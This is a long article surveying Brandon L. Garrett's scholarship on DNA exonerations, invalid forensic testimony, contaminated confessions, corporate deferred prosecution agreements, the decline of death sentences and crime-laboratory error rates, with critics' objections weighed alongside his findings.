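# Brandon L. Garrett's career in wrongful convictions, forensic science and criminal justice AI

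## How did Garrett become a scholar of wrongful convictions, and what did he find?

Brandon L. Garrett is an American law professor who studies how criminal cases go wrong. He became known for collecting the trial records of people whom DNA tests later cleared and identifying the evidence that had led to their convictions. He has taught at Duke University since 2018 and holds its David W. Ichel chair in law.

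Garrett's early work focuses on DNA exonerations, in which convicted people are cleared after DNA testing shows they did not commit the crime. Much of it concerns forensic evidence, which comes from the scientific or technical examination of traces such as DNA, fingerprints, hair or bullets. Both topics involve due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes a person's life, liberty or property. Defendants usually rely on this guarantee when they object to a suggestive police lineup or a forced confession.

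### From welfare hearings to the law school

Garrett earned a philosophy degree at Yale in 1997 and then worked at the Urban Justice Center in New York until 1998. There, according to his curriculum vitae, he represented poor clients in hearings over welfare, Medicaid and housing. He had wanted to paint, but working with homeless people who had lost their benefits under welfare reform changed his mind, he told the Charlottesville newspaper The Hook for its article *Garrett's DNA*. He graduated from Columbia Law School in 2001 and clerked for a year for Judge Pierre Leval of the federal appeals court in New York.

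Garrett was a civil rights fellow at Cochran, Neufeld & Scheck from 2002 to 2004. Two of its partners, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, had founded the Innocence Project, which uses DNA testing to free wrongly convicted people. (Official biographies, including Duke University's *Brandon L Garrett*, use the firm's later name, Neufeld, Scheck & Brustin.) After some months at another New York firm, Beldock, Levine & Hoffman, he joined the University of Virginia's law faculty in June 2005. He became a full professor in August 2010 and held a series of named chairs there from 2011.

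Garrett kept thinking about one client from his years with Neufeld, a young soldier who had a minor traffic accident near where someone had just raped an elderly woman. Detectives questioned the soldier for many hours, and he confessed. Garrett told the story in the University of Virginia's *U.Va. Law Professor Brandon Garrett's Book Examines Wrongful Conviction*, explaining that the soldier thought he could go home if he "just parroted" what the detectives demanded. A jury convicted him, and he spent ten years in prison before DNA testing proved his innocence. Garrett wanted to know whether cases like his clients' were typical, but nobody had collected the records needed to find out.

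### What the courts did with 200 innocent people

Garrett's *Judging Innocence* (2008) covers the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction, from Gary Dotson in 1989 to Jerry Miller in April 2007. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of them. Forensic evidence supported 57% of the convictions, informant testimony supported 18%, and 16% of the exonerees had falsely confessed. These figures overlap because most cases rested on more than one kind of evidence.

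The larger part of the study concerned what happened after trial. Of the 200, 133 had at least one written court decision that gave reasons. Garrett coded every claim they had raised on appeal or in later challenges, and how the courts ruled. For comparison, he paired each of the 121 people in this group who had not been sentenced to death with another convict from the same state who had been convicted of the same crimes and had a reported decision in the same year. He accepted the first case that fit, before checking how the appeal had ended. No DNA test had confirmed or refuted guilt in the matched cases.

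One matched pair was Ronnie Bullock and Daniel Holland. Bullock received sixty years in Illinois for raping a nine-year-old girl, after she and another child picked him out of lineups. Every court he petitioned turned him down until a DNA test cleared him in 1994. Holland also received sixty years in Illinois, for rape and kidnapping. He had confessed on a day when he suffered two fractured ribs and had what the trial court called a "very severe physical confrontation" with police. An appeals court threw out the confession, but the Illinois Supreme Court reinstated it. Holland asked for a DNA test in 1996, but a judge refused, and it remains unknown whether Holland was guilty. He apparently died in prison in 2005.

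Before DNA testing cleared them, 18 of the 133 exonerees (14%) had won a reversal, which Garrett defined as an order for a new trial that survived further appeal. Capital cases, where reversals are common, raised that rate, with 7 of the 12 people sentenced to death winning one. Among the other 121 exonerees, 11 (9%) won a reversal, compared with 12 (10%) of their matches, a difference that is not statistically significant. In noncapital cases, then, appeals courts reversed the exonerees' convictions no more often than those of other people convicted of the same crimes.

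Garrett also concluded that rape and murder trials in general are unusually prone to error, because studies of criminal review as a whole find reversal rates of only 1% to 2%. This conclusion is less well supported, since his own rates cover only people with written opinions, and courts tend to write about claims they think worth discussing. The matched group is the fair comparison, but with only 121 people on each side, a true gap of seven percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The groups also differ in who made the identifications. Acquaintances of the accused did so in 18 of 65 matched cases with eyewitnesses, against 8 of 158 among the exonerees, and in such cases the dispute is usually over consent, not identity. Still, about half the reversals in the matched group rested on weak or misleading factual evidence rather than procedural errors, which suggests that at least some appeals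 judges saw the same problem in those trials.

He had first hoped to compare the exonerees with prisoners whose guilt a DNA test had confirmed, but he set the comparison aside. He found 63 such prisoners. Only 36 had written decisions, and 15 of those were death penalty cases, often last-minute attempts to stop an execution.

Of the exonerees convicted of rape, 73% were Black or Hispanic, while minorities made up about 37% of rape convicts in a national survey. *DNA Testing Marks Beginning of a New Civil Rights Movement, Garrett Says*, a University of Virginia School of Law news report on a talk he gave, presented such numbers as proof of racial bias. Garrett is more cautious in his article. Exonerations cluster in big cities, and minorities made up 68% of felony rape defendants in the 75 largest counties, so geography explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

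### Forensic testimony

The next study began when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (NAS), which was examining the state of forensic science at Congress's request, asked how often invalid forensic testimony had featured in the exonerees' trials. Garrett could not tell from court opinions and news reports, so he and Neufeld looked for the trial transcripts. Forensic analysts had testified at the trials of 156 exonerees, and they found transcripts for 137 of them.

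*Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009) reported that prosecution analysts had given invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60%. Testimony was invalid if the analyst stated a conclusion that misused the available data or had no data behind it. The term does not cover laboratory errors, and it implies nothing about the analyst's honesty. At Dotson's trial, for example, the laboratory work was sound but the testimony was invalid. The analyst told the jury that the semen came from a man with type B blood, like Dotson and 11% of white people. But the victim was also type B, and her fluids were mixed into the sample. The type B substances could all have been hers, hiding those of the rapist, so the 11% figure was worthless and any man could have been the source.

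Garrett and Neufeld sorted the testimony into six types, and some trials contained more than one.

| What the analyst did | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presented evidence that proved nothing as incriminating | 48 | Dotson's blood type |
| Explained away evidence that pointed to someone else | 23 | Blaming bacteria for a blood type that neither the accused nor the victim had |
| Gave a wrong statistic | 13 | Halving a blood-type frequency of 35% because only men could be suspects |
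| Gave a number with no data behind it | 5 | A "1 in 10,000" chance that two hairs came from anyone else |
| Claimed a likelihood in words, without data | 19 | Calling the chance of another person having similar hair remote |
| Declared that the trace came from the defendant | 6 | Matching a bite mark to one man's teeth |

Most of the invalid testimony concerned blood typing and similar tests on body fluids, where it appeared in 57 of 100 trials. Microscopic hair comparison came next, with 25 of 65. Fingerprint testimony was invalid in only 1 of 13 trials, and DNA testimony in 3 of 11.

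The coding was open to bias. Garrett and Neufeld had both represented exonerees in the sample, and Neufeld's organization had represented a great many of them. The students who rechecked the transcripts could also see the original coding. However, outside scientists reviewed the categories, and Garrett and Neufeld put the transcripts online for anyone to check. They were also lenient in counting testimony as valid when an analyst called a hair "consistent with" the defendant's, since a jury that never hears how common such hair is may read a good deal into the phrase.

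Garrett and Neufeld found that the invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states, and that 61 of the analysts gave it in only one of the trials. A few rogue analysts cannot explain a problem that widespread. Defenders of the forensic profession had treated such scandals as exceptions. When the work of Joyce Gilchrist, an Oklahoma City police chemist, came under investigation, Senator Orrin Hatch called it an "isolated situation" that should not taint thousands of honest analysts. Garrett and Neufeld did not dispute the analysts' honesty. Defense lawyers did not catch the invalid testimony either, and University of Virginia (2009) reported that only 19 of these defendants had an expert of their own.

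The authors did not claim that the testimony caused the convictions. Dotson's accuser, for example, had identified him, and a jury might have convicted him on her word alone. But in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), which gave defendants the right to question the analysts behind laboratory reports, the Supreme Court's majority cited the study as showing that invalid testimony had contributed to 60% of the convictions.

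### Confessions with details in them

Forty of the first 250 DNA exonerees had confessed to crimes they did not commit. Psychologists had long studied why people give in under questioning. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), Garrett examined what the confessions contained. He had expected a false confession to "look flimsy", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *When the Innocent Confess*, but almost none did. He found trial or pretrial records for 38 of the 40, and in 36 of those cases police reported that the suspect had supplied specific, accurate details of the crime. In 27, detectives stressed that the details matched other evidence or were unknown to the public.

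Jeffrey Deskovic was a teenager in New York State when a classmate, a fifteen-year-old girl, was murdered. He was eager to help the police, who questioned him over several sessions but recorded only 35 minutes. He supposedly drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes and mentioned a Gatorade bottle as a weapon. Police testified that they searched again the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. DNA tests before the trial excluded him as the source of the semen. The prosecutor suggested that the girl might have had another partner and told the jury that police had disclosed nothing to Deskovic. Deskovic was convicted and served more than fifteen years. In 2006, a new DNA test matched a man convicted of another murder, who then confessed.

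Deskovic had not been there, so somebody must have given him the details. Garrett calls this contamination, a term he took from earlier researchers. A detective who is sure of his suspect can contaminate a confession without noticing, by asking leading questions or showing photographs. The inference that an innocent suspect was given the details is the firmest in Garrett's early work, because it needs no statistics. It follows from the suspect's innocence and the fact that only the killer and the police knew the details. It is usually impossible to establish how the suspect learned them. The district attorney's later inquiry into the Deskovic case allowed that police questioning around the high school might have spread the facts as rumor, though Garrett thought direct disclosure far more likely. Without a full recording, there is no way to tell.

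Courts were poorly placed to catch the problem because they ask whether police gave the required warnings and whether the suspect spoke voluntarily, not whether the confession is reliable. A detailed confession also tends to reassure judges. Of the 40 suspects, 26 were mentally disabled, under eighteen or both, according to ABA Journal's *False Confessions Often Filled with Details Supplied, Perhaps Unwittingly, by Police*. Garrett mainly recommends recording interrogations from beginning to end, but he concedes that 40 cases cannot show whether the false convictions this prevents outnumber the true confessions it discourages.

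His follow-up essay, *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015), described a second wave of such cases, which brought his count to 66. Leo (2013) cites a higher Innocence Project tally of 78 false confessions in 302 DNA exonerations, or 26%, against Garrett's 16% of the first 250. Since Garrett had reached only 66 two years later, the two tallies must use different criteria, and the share of "false confessions" in any summary depends on which criteria its compiler used.

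### The 250 cases

*Convicting the Innocent* (Harvard University Press, 2011) brought this work together for the first 250 exonerees. Garrett described his method in *Judges and Wrongful Convictions* (2012). He wrote to lawyers, court clerks and court reporters around the country, and obtained transcripts for 207 of the 234 exonerees who had gone to trial and hearing records for 11 of the 16 who had pleaded guilty. Student assistants helped him read and code them, with support from the law school and a grant from the Open Society Institute.

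Eyewitnesses had misidentified 190 of the 250, or 76%. Nearly all of these witnesses were certain at trial, but according to the transcripts, in 92 of 161 trials (57%) the witness had earlier been unsure or had picked someone else. In 125 (78%) there was evidence that police had steered the choice, with a remark, with a lineup in which the suspect stood out, or by showing the witness only one man. McKinley Cromedy's accuser had seen his photograph among thousands and not picked it. Almost eight months later she saw him in the street, and police showed him to her by himself behind one-way glass. In court she was "absolutely sure" of what turned out to be a mistaken identification.

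The number of cases known to involve forensic evidence also rose with the use of transcripts, because court opinions and news stories had often left that evidence out. In *Actual Innocence and Wrongful Convictions* (2017), Garrett reported forensic evidence in 234 of the first 330 exonerations, or 71%.

The book again examined why appeals had failed. Courts had issued written decisions in the cases of 165 of the 250 exonerees. The table shows what kinds of evidence had helped to convict those 165, and what happened when they challenged it.

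| Evidence at trial | Exonerees | Challenged it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness | 124 (75%) | 70 | 5 |
| Forensic | 112 (68%) | 36 | 6 |
| Informant | 45 (27%) | 16 | 4 |
| False confession | 22 (13%) | 13 | 1 |

Many exonerees had never challenged the central evidence against them, and those who did nearly always lost. Judges found an error but called it harmless in 30% of the cases, and they described the evidence of guilt as "overwhelming" in 10%. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected Larry Youngblood's claim that police had violated due process by failing to preserve biological evidence that might have cleared him. Twelve years later, a test using better technology on the degraded sample cleared him.

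Garrett attributed the errors to "bad barrels, and not a few bad apples," meaning ordinary practices that let well-meaning people convict the innocent.

### How far the inference reaches

Reviewers from the innocence movement praised the book. One of them, Dow (2011), directs the Texas Innocence Network. In *Errors of judgment*, Dow accepted Garrett's image of the exonerations as the tip of an iceberg but pointed out that nobody knows how big the iceberg is.

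The sample cannot be used to estimate how often courts convict innocent people. Of the first 200 exonerees, 71% had a conviction for rape, 22% for rape and murder and 6% for murder alone, because these crimes leave semen or blood that can be tested. Courts convict fewer than 2% of felony defendants of rape or murder. Almost all the exonerees had gone to trial, whereas most convictions, even for murder, come from guilty pleas. Most of the trials also took place in the 1980s, before DNA testing was routine. Garrett acknowledges these limits and has declined to estimate a general rate. Thomas, in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*, found that others' estimates ranged from 0.027% to 15%, with most between 0.5% and 2%.

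Prosecutors argued for the low end of that range. Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor, had written in *A Truth-Based Justice System?* (2004) that true exonerations are "extremely rare events", a few hundred among millions of arrests, and that the word "exoneration" should be reserved for people who are literally innocent. When Garrett wrote *Learning What We Can from DNA* (2012), the lead essay for an online debate at Cato Unbound, Marquis replied in *Rightful Convictions* (2012) that Garrett was using one genuine death row exoneration to suggest an epidemic. Justice Antonin Scalia had made a related argument in *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), that exonerations show the system correcting itself and that their number implies an insignificant risk.

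Garrett's use of the word is sound, because his list leaves out convictions that DNA evidence weakened without strongly indicating innocence. Marquis's arithmetic is a weaker objection than it looks. Reason's *How Many More Are Innocent?* complained that he had arbitrarily multiplied some 200 DNA exonerations by ten, but his decision to divide by all convictions matters more. Most convictions leave no DNA that could expose a mistake, so dividing exposed mistakes by all convictions gives a minimum for the error rate, not the rate itself. As for whether the system corrects itself, 86% of the exonerees with written decisions won nothing from the courts until the DNA results came in. Many had to fight officials for access to the evidence, and some needed a governor's pardon even after the test had cleared them. Garrett's reply in the debate, *Contaminated Confessions and Other Lessons of DNA*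 (2012), was milder, saying that constantly looking for improvements does not impugn the justice system.

Social scientists raise a harder objection, which is that showing that suggestive lineups or informants cause wrongful convictions requires knowing how often they also appear in correct ones. Garrett built a comparison group for the appeals but not for the trials, because he had no transcripts for the matched cases. His percentages therefore describe how often each practice appeared in wrongful convictions. Evidence that a practice causes error has to come from experiments, and there are thousands of these on eyewitness memory. Contaminated confessions and invented hair statistics are different because they are faults whether or not the defendant is guilty.

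### Influence on science panels and state rules

Garrett and Neufeld presented early results to the NAS committee in September 2007 and sent it a written report in February 2008. In its 2009 report, the committee found that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link a trace to one individual with a high degree of certainty. It also called for standard terminology in forensic reports and testimony, the remedy that their transcripts most directly supported. It is impossible to say how much their evidence influenced the committee. Congress never created the national forensic institute that the committee wanted.

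Garrett's influence on state eyewitness rules is less clear, because the leading reforms began before his studies. New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed Cromedy's conviction in 1999, before anyone knew he was innocent, because the trial judge had refused to warn jurors about the risk of error when a white witness identifies a Black suspect. In 2001 the state's attorney general became the first to require that lineups be run by an officer who does not know which person is the suspect. The court's 2011 *Henderson* decision, which rewrote the test for eyewitness evidence based on psychological research, grew out of hearings in which the Innocence Project took part. Oregon's Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in 2012. Garrett provided the best statistics for these reforms and lobbied for them at home in Virginia, addressing the state's crime commission in 2010 and a legislative committee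 in 2014.

He played his most direct part that same year, as a member of the NAS committee that wrote *Identifying the Culprit*, a report on eyewitness identification. It recommended blind lineups, standard instructions, a record of the witness's confidence and video of the whole procedure. The US Department of Justice adopted guidelines for federal agencies in 2017. Garrett wrote that year that many local police departments, and perhaps most, were still using outdated methods.

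## What do his books on corporate crime, the death penalty and crime laboratories argue?

Between 2014 and 2021 Garrett published three more books for general readers. For the first two, on corporate crime and the death penalty, he again began by collecting records that no agency kept in one place. For the third, on crime laboratories, he relied more on experiments, including some of his own.

### *Too Big to Jail*

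In *Too Big to Jail* (Harvard University Press, 2014), Garrett examined what federal prosecutors do when the offender is a company. The government had no official list of corporate offenders, so he made one. It covered more than 2,000 convictions, mostly guilty pleas, and more than 300 agreements that let a company avoid conviction, according to the Chicago law professor McAdams, in *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*

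Under federal law, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits a crime on the job and for the company's benefit. Guilt is therefore fairly easy to prove, but prosecutors worry that a conviction will harm others. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, collapsed after its conviction for obstruction of justice, and the Supreme Court reversed the verdict too late to save it. In *Too Vast to Succeed*, the law professor Miriam Baer reads Garrett as arguing that fear of this harm makes prosecutors compromise too much.

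Their main tool is the deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a criminal charge in court but agree not to pursue it for a set period. In return, the company usually admits wrongdoing, pays a fine and promises reforms, such as ethics training or a new compliance department. Some agreements also require the company to pay for an outside monitor to check that the reforms happen. If prosecutors are satisfied at the end of the period, which averaged two years and three months, they have the charge dismissed and the company has no conviction. If the company breaks the agreement, they can pursue the charge. A non-prosecution agreement has similar terms, but prosecutors file no charge and no judge is involved.

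Prosecutors in Brooklyn devised this arrangement in the 1930s for juveniles in trouble for the first time. Garrett found only 14 corporate agreements of either kind before 2001. Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, noted in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books that there were about 35 a year between 2007 and 2012. When the book came out, no judge had rejected such an agreement.

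In about two thirds of the agreements with public companies, prosecutors charged no employees. Fines were rising, but a few enormous cases accounted for most of the increase. From the mid-1990s to 2005, total corporate fines exceeded $1 billion in only one year, and from 2006 they never fell below $1.8 billion. The agreements varied a great deal. The accounting firm KPMG, which had sold fraudulent tax shelters, had to pay $456 million, accept a monitor and close its private tax practice. Garrett could not find out why some companies got an agreement and others had to plead guilty. He told Corporate Crime Reporter, for its article *Too Big to Jail*, that prosecutors usually demanded guilty pleas for environmental crimes and gave agreements for foreign bribery, though nothing about the crimes required it.

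Pfizer's record is the best evidence that the promised reforms can fail. The drug company signed its first deferred prosecution agreement in 2002, after a subsidiary had paid bribes to get one of its drugs onto a preferred list. By 2004 Pfizer had signed a second, over illegal marketing by the same subsidiary. Another subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2007. In 2009 the parent company paid $2.3 billion over illegal marketing and promised more compliance work, and in 2012 it signed another agreement, over bribes to foreign officials. According to Rakoff, prosecutors did not charge the senior executives involved in any of these cases.

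Garrett wanted prosecutors to keep the agreements but use them less, and to insist more often on guilty pleas or trials, with higher fines and more frequent bans on government contracts. He argued that judges should review the terms and that monitors should report to the judge. He also wanted prosecutors to charge individuals as well as companies, and to publish more about how they choose monitors, since some had given the work to former colleagues. Chris Christie, as a federal prosecutor, had picked his former boss John Ashcroft for a monitoring job worth tens of millions of dollars.

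McAdams admired the data but thought that two of Garrett's complaints conflicted. Garrett said that nobody knows how much corporate crime there is or how companies respond to punishment. McAdams asked how, without knowing those things, anyone could know that prosecutors are too lenient, as Garrett also said. A fine deters if it outweighs the expected gain from the crime, which depends on how often offenders get caught. Companies also pay civil penalties and damages, which Garrett had recorded but mostly left out when he judged fines to be too low. Prosecutors may also have given up a guilty plea in return for something more valuable, such as evidence against executives.

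McAdams is right about the size of fines, because Garrett's archive of what companies paid cannot show whether they paid enough without an estimate of undetected crime. The criticism does less to weaken Garrett's case for openness, which McAdams found persuasive. The examples conflict on whether the agreements reform companies. BP pleaded guilty over a refinery explosion that killed 15 workers, and then again over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11. But Siemens became something of a model of compliance after its bribery case. To settle the question, someone would have to follow all the companies for years and compare those that signed agreements with similar ones that did not.

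Rakoff had a different objection. He doubted that prosecuting companies makes sense at all, since innocent shareholders and employees bear much of the punishment. He suggested that sending a few guilty executives to prison might deter more crime than any compliance program, and at less cost. Garrett's finding on uncharged employees supports Rakoff's position at least as well as it supports Garrett's. Lawrence Summers, the former Treasury secretary, wrote about the subject in the *Financial Times* at about the same time.

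Garrett put his data online, where it grew into the Corporate Prosecution Registry, a public database that the law schools at Virginia and Duke run together. Users can look up federal cases against companies and read the agreements. He drew on this work in his 2019 article *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*. In December 2023, he testified on corporate crime before the Senate.

### *End of Its Rope*

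In *End of Its Rope* (Harvard University Press, 2017), Garrett turned to the death penalty and tried to explain why prosecutors were using it less. In the mid-1990s, American courts sentenced more than 300 people to death each year, in as many as 200 counties. In 2015 they sentenced 51 people in 38 counties, and in 2016 about 30 people in 27 counties.

Local prosecutors decide whether to seek a death sentence, so Garrett needed figures for each county, and nobody had them for the whole country. According to UVA Law, he worked with a law librarian and a group of students to code more than 5,000 death sentences from 1991 to 2016, using court rulings and government records. In *The American Death Penalty Decline*, Desai, Garrett and Jakubow (2017) then compared counties with one another and tracked each county over time. They could test, for example, whether a county with many white murder victims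 had more death sentences than its murder rate alone would predict.

Counties with more murders had more death sentences, and sentences fell when murders did. But death sentences fell much more steeply than murders, so something else must have contributed too. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, a separate study by David McCord and Talia Roitberg Harmon attributed just over half of the fall between 1994 and 2014 to a drop in the number of murders eligible for a death sentence. The causes of that drop included lower murder rates, abolition in six states, and Supreme Court rulings that exempted juveniles and people with intellectual disabilities.

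Garrett also found more death sentences in counties with large Black populations and in counties with more white murder victims. He called the second pattern a "white lives matter" effect in The Marshall Project's *What's Behind the Decline in the Death Penalty?* (2017). The population finding is less secure, because Amidon and Eassey (2021), in *Examining the county-level political considerations associated with declining reliance on the death penalty*, studied counties from 1990 to 2010 and found no direct link between the size of the Black population and use of the death penalty. Party politics, religious fundamentalism and economic conditions fitted their data better. The victim finding may partly reflect the type of crime rather than racial bias, if white victims more often die in robberies and other crimes that make a murderer eligible for the death penalty.

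Counties that had imposed more death sentences in the past went on to impose more. Garrett calls this "muscle memory". Prosecutors in an office that has won death sentences know how to seek them and keep doing so. A loss can break the habit, because a capital trial costs a county a great deal and a prosecutor who spends the money and loses may not try again. By 2017 only eight of the 15 capital trials in Texas since 2015 had ended in a death sentence, and prosecutors in Virginia had failed to win one more than half the time since 2005. Past sentences may, however, reflect things that the data do not measure, such as a zealous district attorney or a conservative local jury pool. If so, habit explains less of the pattern than it appears to.

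Garrett's most original finding is that death sentences fell more in states with statewide capital defense offices than in states that left the choice of lawyer to local judges or counties. In the 1980s, many states paid so little for capital defense that defendants got lawyers who were drunk or slept through the trial. Some states later set up statewide offices with their own lawyers and investigators. These teams include social workers who trace the defendant's life through school, medical and foster care records and find people who can testify about childhood abuse or mental illness. Juries had seldom heard such evidence before.

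In *End Of Its Rope*, a review of the book, Steiker (2018) called this the first empirical evidence of a link that capital defenders had long taken for granted. Steiker, a law professor who has written on the death penalty, found the result completely convincing. It is still a correlation, because states did not set up defense offices at random, and a legislature willing to pay for one may already have been turning against executions. A causal reading is plausible because each step in the explanation is known: the office finds the evidence, the jury hears it, and jurors who hear it often choose a life sentence.

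These county and state patterns are all associations, and Garrett's data don't show exactly how much each cause contributed to the decline. He rejected, or at least played down, two explanations that other people thought obvious. The first was that exonerations had made juries more merciful. Garrett doubted this, even though his own earlier book had done much to publicize wrongful convictions. People who oppose the death penalty outright cannot serve on capital juries, and Florida continued to sentence a comparatively large number of people to death despite having more death row exonerations than any other state.

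The second is life without parole, which gives jurors a severe alternative to death. Garrett found hardly any link between the year a state adopted it and the fall in death sentences. Steiker replied that Garrett had measured from the wrong date, because jurors often went on believing that a "life" prisoner would get out. Garrett then measured from the date when judges began telling jurors about the new sentence, in states where they did, and found some correlation, though still a weak one. His willingness to recheck speaks well of him, but the change also shows how much such results depend on the choice of date.

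Garrett disliked life without parole and called it the "other death penalty." More than 50,000 prisoners were serving it in 2017, against about 2,800 on death row. Joseph Sledge, an innocent man in North Carolina, had received two life sentences and so had no right to a state-paid lawyer once his appeals ran out. He wrote his own petitions for decades, and DNA tests cleared him after almost forty years.

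The book opens with a prediction that the United States can abolish the death penalty "not in a matter of generations, but in a matter of years." Steiker was unconvinced, since voters in Nebraska had just restored the death penalty and those in California had declined to end it. She thought only a Supreme Court ruling could make abolition last. She also doubted Garrett's larger hope that abolition would lead to reform of the whole system, because capital cases attract attention to bad lawyers and bad evidence, and without them the same faults in ordinary cases might go unnoticed.

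Nine years later, the fall in death sentences has held. Courts imposed 39 in 2017, by the count in Desai and Garrett (2019), in *The State of the Death Penalty*, and 22 in 2025, by the provisional count in the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025). In that year 56% of the juries that had to choose between life and death chose life. Another 12 death sentences followed in the first half of 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). (Garrett has served on the Center's board.)

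Executions, by contrast, have risen. There were 48 in 2025, the most in 15 years, and Florida carried out 19 of them after only one in 2024. Lotz (2026), in *America is seeing an uptick in executions*, counted 24 by early September 2026, with ten more scheduled. Florida reached 20 for the year on November 19, a state record, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026). Most people executed now were sentenced long ago, so a governor who wants more executions does not need new death sentences. Garrett explained why juries and local prosecutors stopped adding to death row, but his forecast of abolition also depended on state and federal politicians, and his county data had little to do with them. Virginia, where he had studied the decline most closely, did abolish the death penalty in 2021.

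### *Autopsy of a Crime Lab*

Garrett had found analysts who overstated their results in the trial transcripts of the first exonerees. *Autopsy of a Crime Lab* (University of California Press, 2021) examines the methods themselves and the laboratories that use them. Keith Allen Harward, one of its cases, faced the death penalty when Virginia tried him in 1982. Dentists matched his teeth to bite marks on a rape victim, and he spent 33 years in prison before DNA tests cleared him. Garrett attributes some such mistakes to biased or badly trained experts, but more often to unreliable methods, according to Rakoff (2023) in *Is 'Forensic Science' A Misnomer?*. Garrett also objects that no federal agency regulates crime laboratories and that experts have claimed "100 percent certainty" without telling jurors how often their methods fail, according to Duke Law (2021).

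Fingerprints are the hardest test of his argument because people trust them most. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and jailed him. Two more FBI examiners and an expert the court appointed for Mayfield confirmed the match. Spanish police then established that the print belonged to an Algerian suspect, and the FBI released Mayfield and apologized. Garrett, writing about the book for the website Rorotoko, blames such mistakes on bias and the lack of objective standards. An examiner looks for features that two prints share and decides from experience when there are enough to call a match.

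Researchers measure examiners' error rates by giving them pairs of fingerprints whose source the researchers know and counting the wrong conclusions. In the best-known experiment, which the FBI supported and Bradford Ulery and colleagues published in 2011, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and they missed 7.5% of the true matches. In 2016 a panel of scientists who advised President Obama concluded from this experiment that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306. From a second study, at a Florida police laboratory, the panel put the upper limit at 1 in 18, though some of those errors may have been clerical. Neither figure supports a claim of infallibility, and the gap between them shows how much error rates depend on the examiners tested and the difficulty of the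 comparisons.

Laboratories use proficiency tests to measure how good individual examiners are, which a jury cannot learn from a general error rate. In a commercial test in 1995, 34 of 156 fingerprint examiners (22%) declared at least one false match. Scores have mostly been better since, but examiners usually know they are taking a test, and the prints are often easier than those from a real crime scene. Garrett wants laboratories to mix test samples into ordinary casework so that examiners cannot tell them apart.

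Bias is a separate problem, since even skilled examiners can see what they expect to see. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave five experienced examiners a pair of prints each and told them it was the FBI's mistaken Mayfield match. Each pair actually came from a case in which that examiner had declared a match years before. Four of the five changed their minds. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that it can. The simple remedy is to keep facts about the case from the examiner until the comparison is finished.

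Examiners reply that the FBI experiment supports them. False matches were very rare, and other participants who independently examined the same pairs caught every one. Laboratories already have a second examiner check each match. This is a good answer if the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's checkers knew the first examiner's conclusion and agreed with the mistake. The Department of Justice also defended the profession in January 2021, when it rejected the scientists' view that only experiments of this kind can establish that a method is valid.

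The dispute over firearms is sharper. Examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. In a 2014 study by the Ames Laboratory, a federal research center in Iowa, 218 examiners made 2,180 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns and declared 22 false matches. They called about a third of the comparisons inconclusive. The error rate is 1% if those answers count as correct, 1.5% if they are excluded, and about 35% if they count as errors. Examiners say that "inconclusive" is the right answer when the marks are poor. Critics reply that examiners can keep their error rate low by avoiding the hard comparisons. Both are right about some of the answers, but the study cannot show which were cautious and which were evasive. The 35% figure is a misleading measure of the danger to defendants, though, because nobody goes to prison on an inconclusive result alone.

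Courts have mostly responded by limiting what examiners may say, and Garrett's experiments with mock jurors test whether that helps. Participants read a short account of a criminal case and decide whether the defendant is guilty, and the wording of the expert's testimony varies between groups. In a 2013 study of fingerprints, Garrett and the law professor Gregory Mitchell found that claiming near certainty made little difference compared with simply reporting a match. Jurors gave the evidence less weight when the expert admitted that he could be wrong. Their later experiment, *Battling to a Draw* (2021), showed that a defense expert could neutralize the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. Mock jurors do not deliberate or watch a witness under questioning, so the size of these effects in real trials is uncertain.

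In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner in a murder case should not have told the jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The evidence before the court supported only testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent or inconsistent with that gun. Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and David Faigman tested this limit in *The Ineffectiveness of the 'Consistent With' Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Testimony* (2025) and, as the title indicates, found that it did not work. The result matters because Garrett and Neufeld had accepted the same phrase, "consistent with", as valid when they coded hair testimony in 2009.

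Most American courts still admit firearms comparisons, some with limits of this kind. A December 2023 amendment to the federal rules of evidence clarified that judges must find an expert's opinion reliable before a jury hears it, which gave defense lawyers a new opportunity to challenge such testimony. If softer wording does not make jurors more careful, judges who doubt the method must either exclude the testimony or make sure jurors hear about its errors. Garrett's experiments support telling jurors about errors, but that requires error rates both sides can agree on, and none yet exist for firearms comparisons.

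## What has he built and overseen since moving to Duke?

Garrett left Virginia for Duke on July 1, 2018, to become the L. Neil Williams, Jr. Professor of Law. He took his current chair, the David W. Ichel Distinguished Professorship, in 2025, though part of his Duke profile still lists the old title. He has also held a post at Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy since 2019. He had mostly worked as a scholar with student assistants at Virginia, but at Duke he set up a research center, and since 2020 he has overseen a court order on bail in Houston.

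### The Wilson Center for Science and Justice

The Center for Science and Justice opened in September 2019. Its guests at the launch were Yusef Salaam and Raymond Santana, two of the five teenagers wrongly convicted over the 1989 attack on a Central Park jogger. Garrett had worked on their case as a young lawyer. Derek Wilson, a Duke alumnus, gave $5 million in 2020, and the center took his name.

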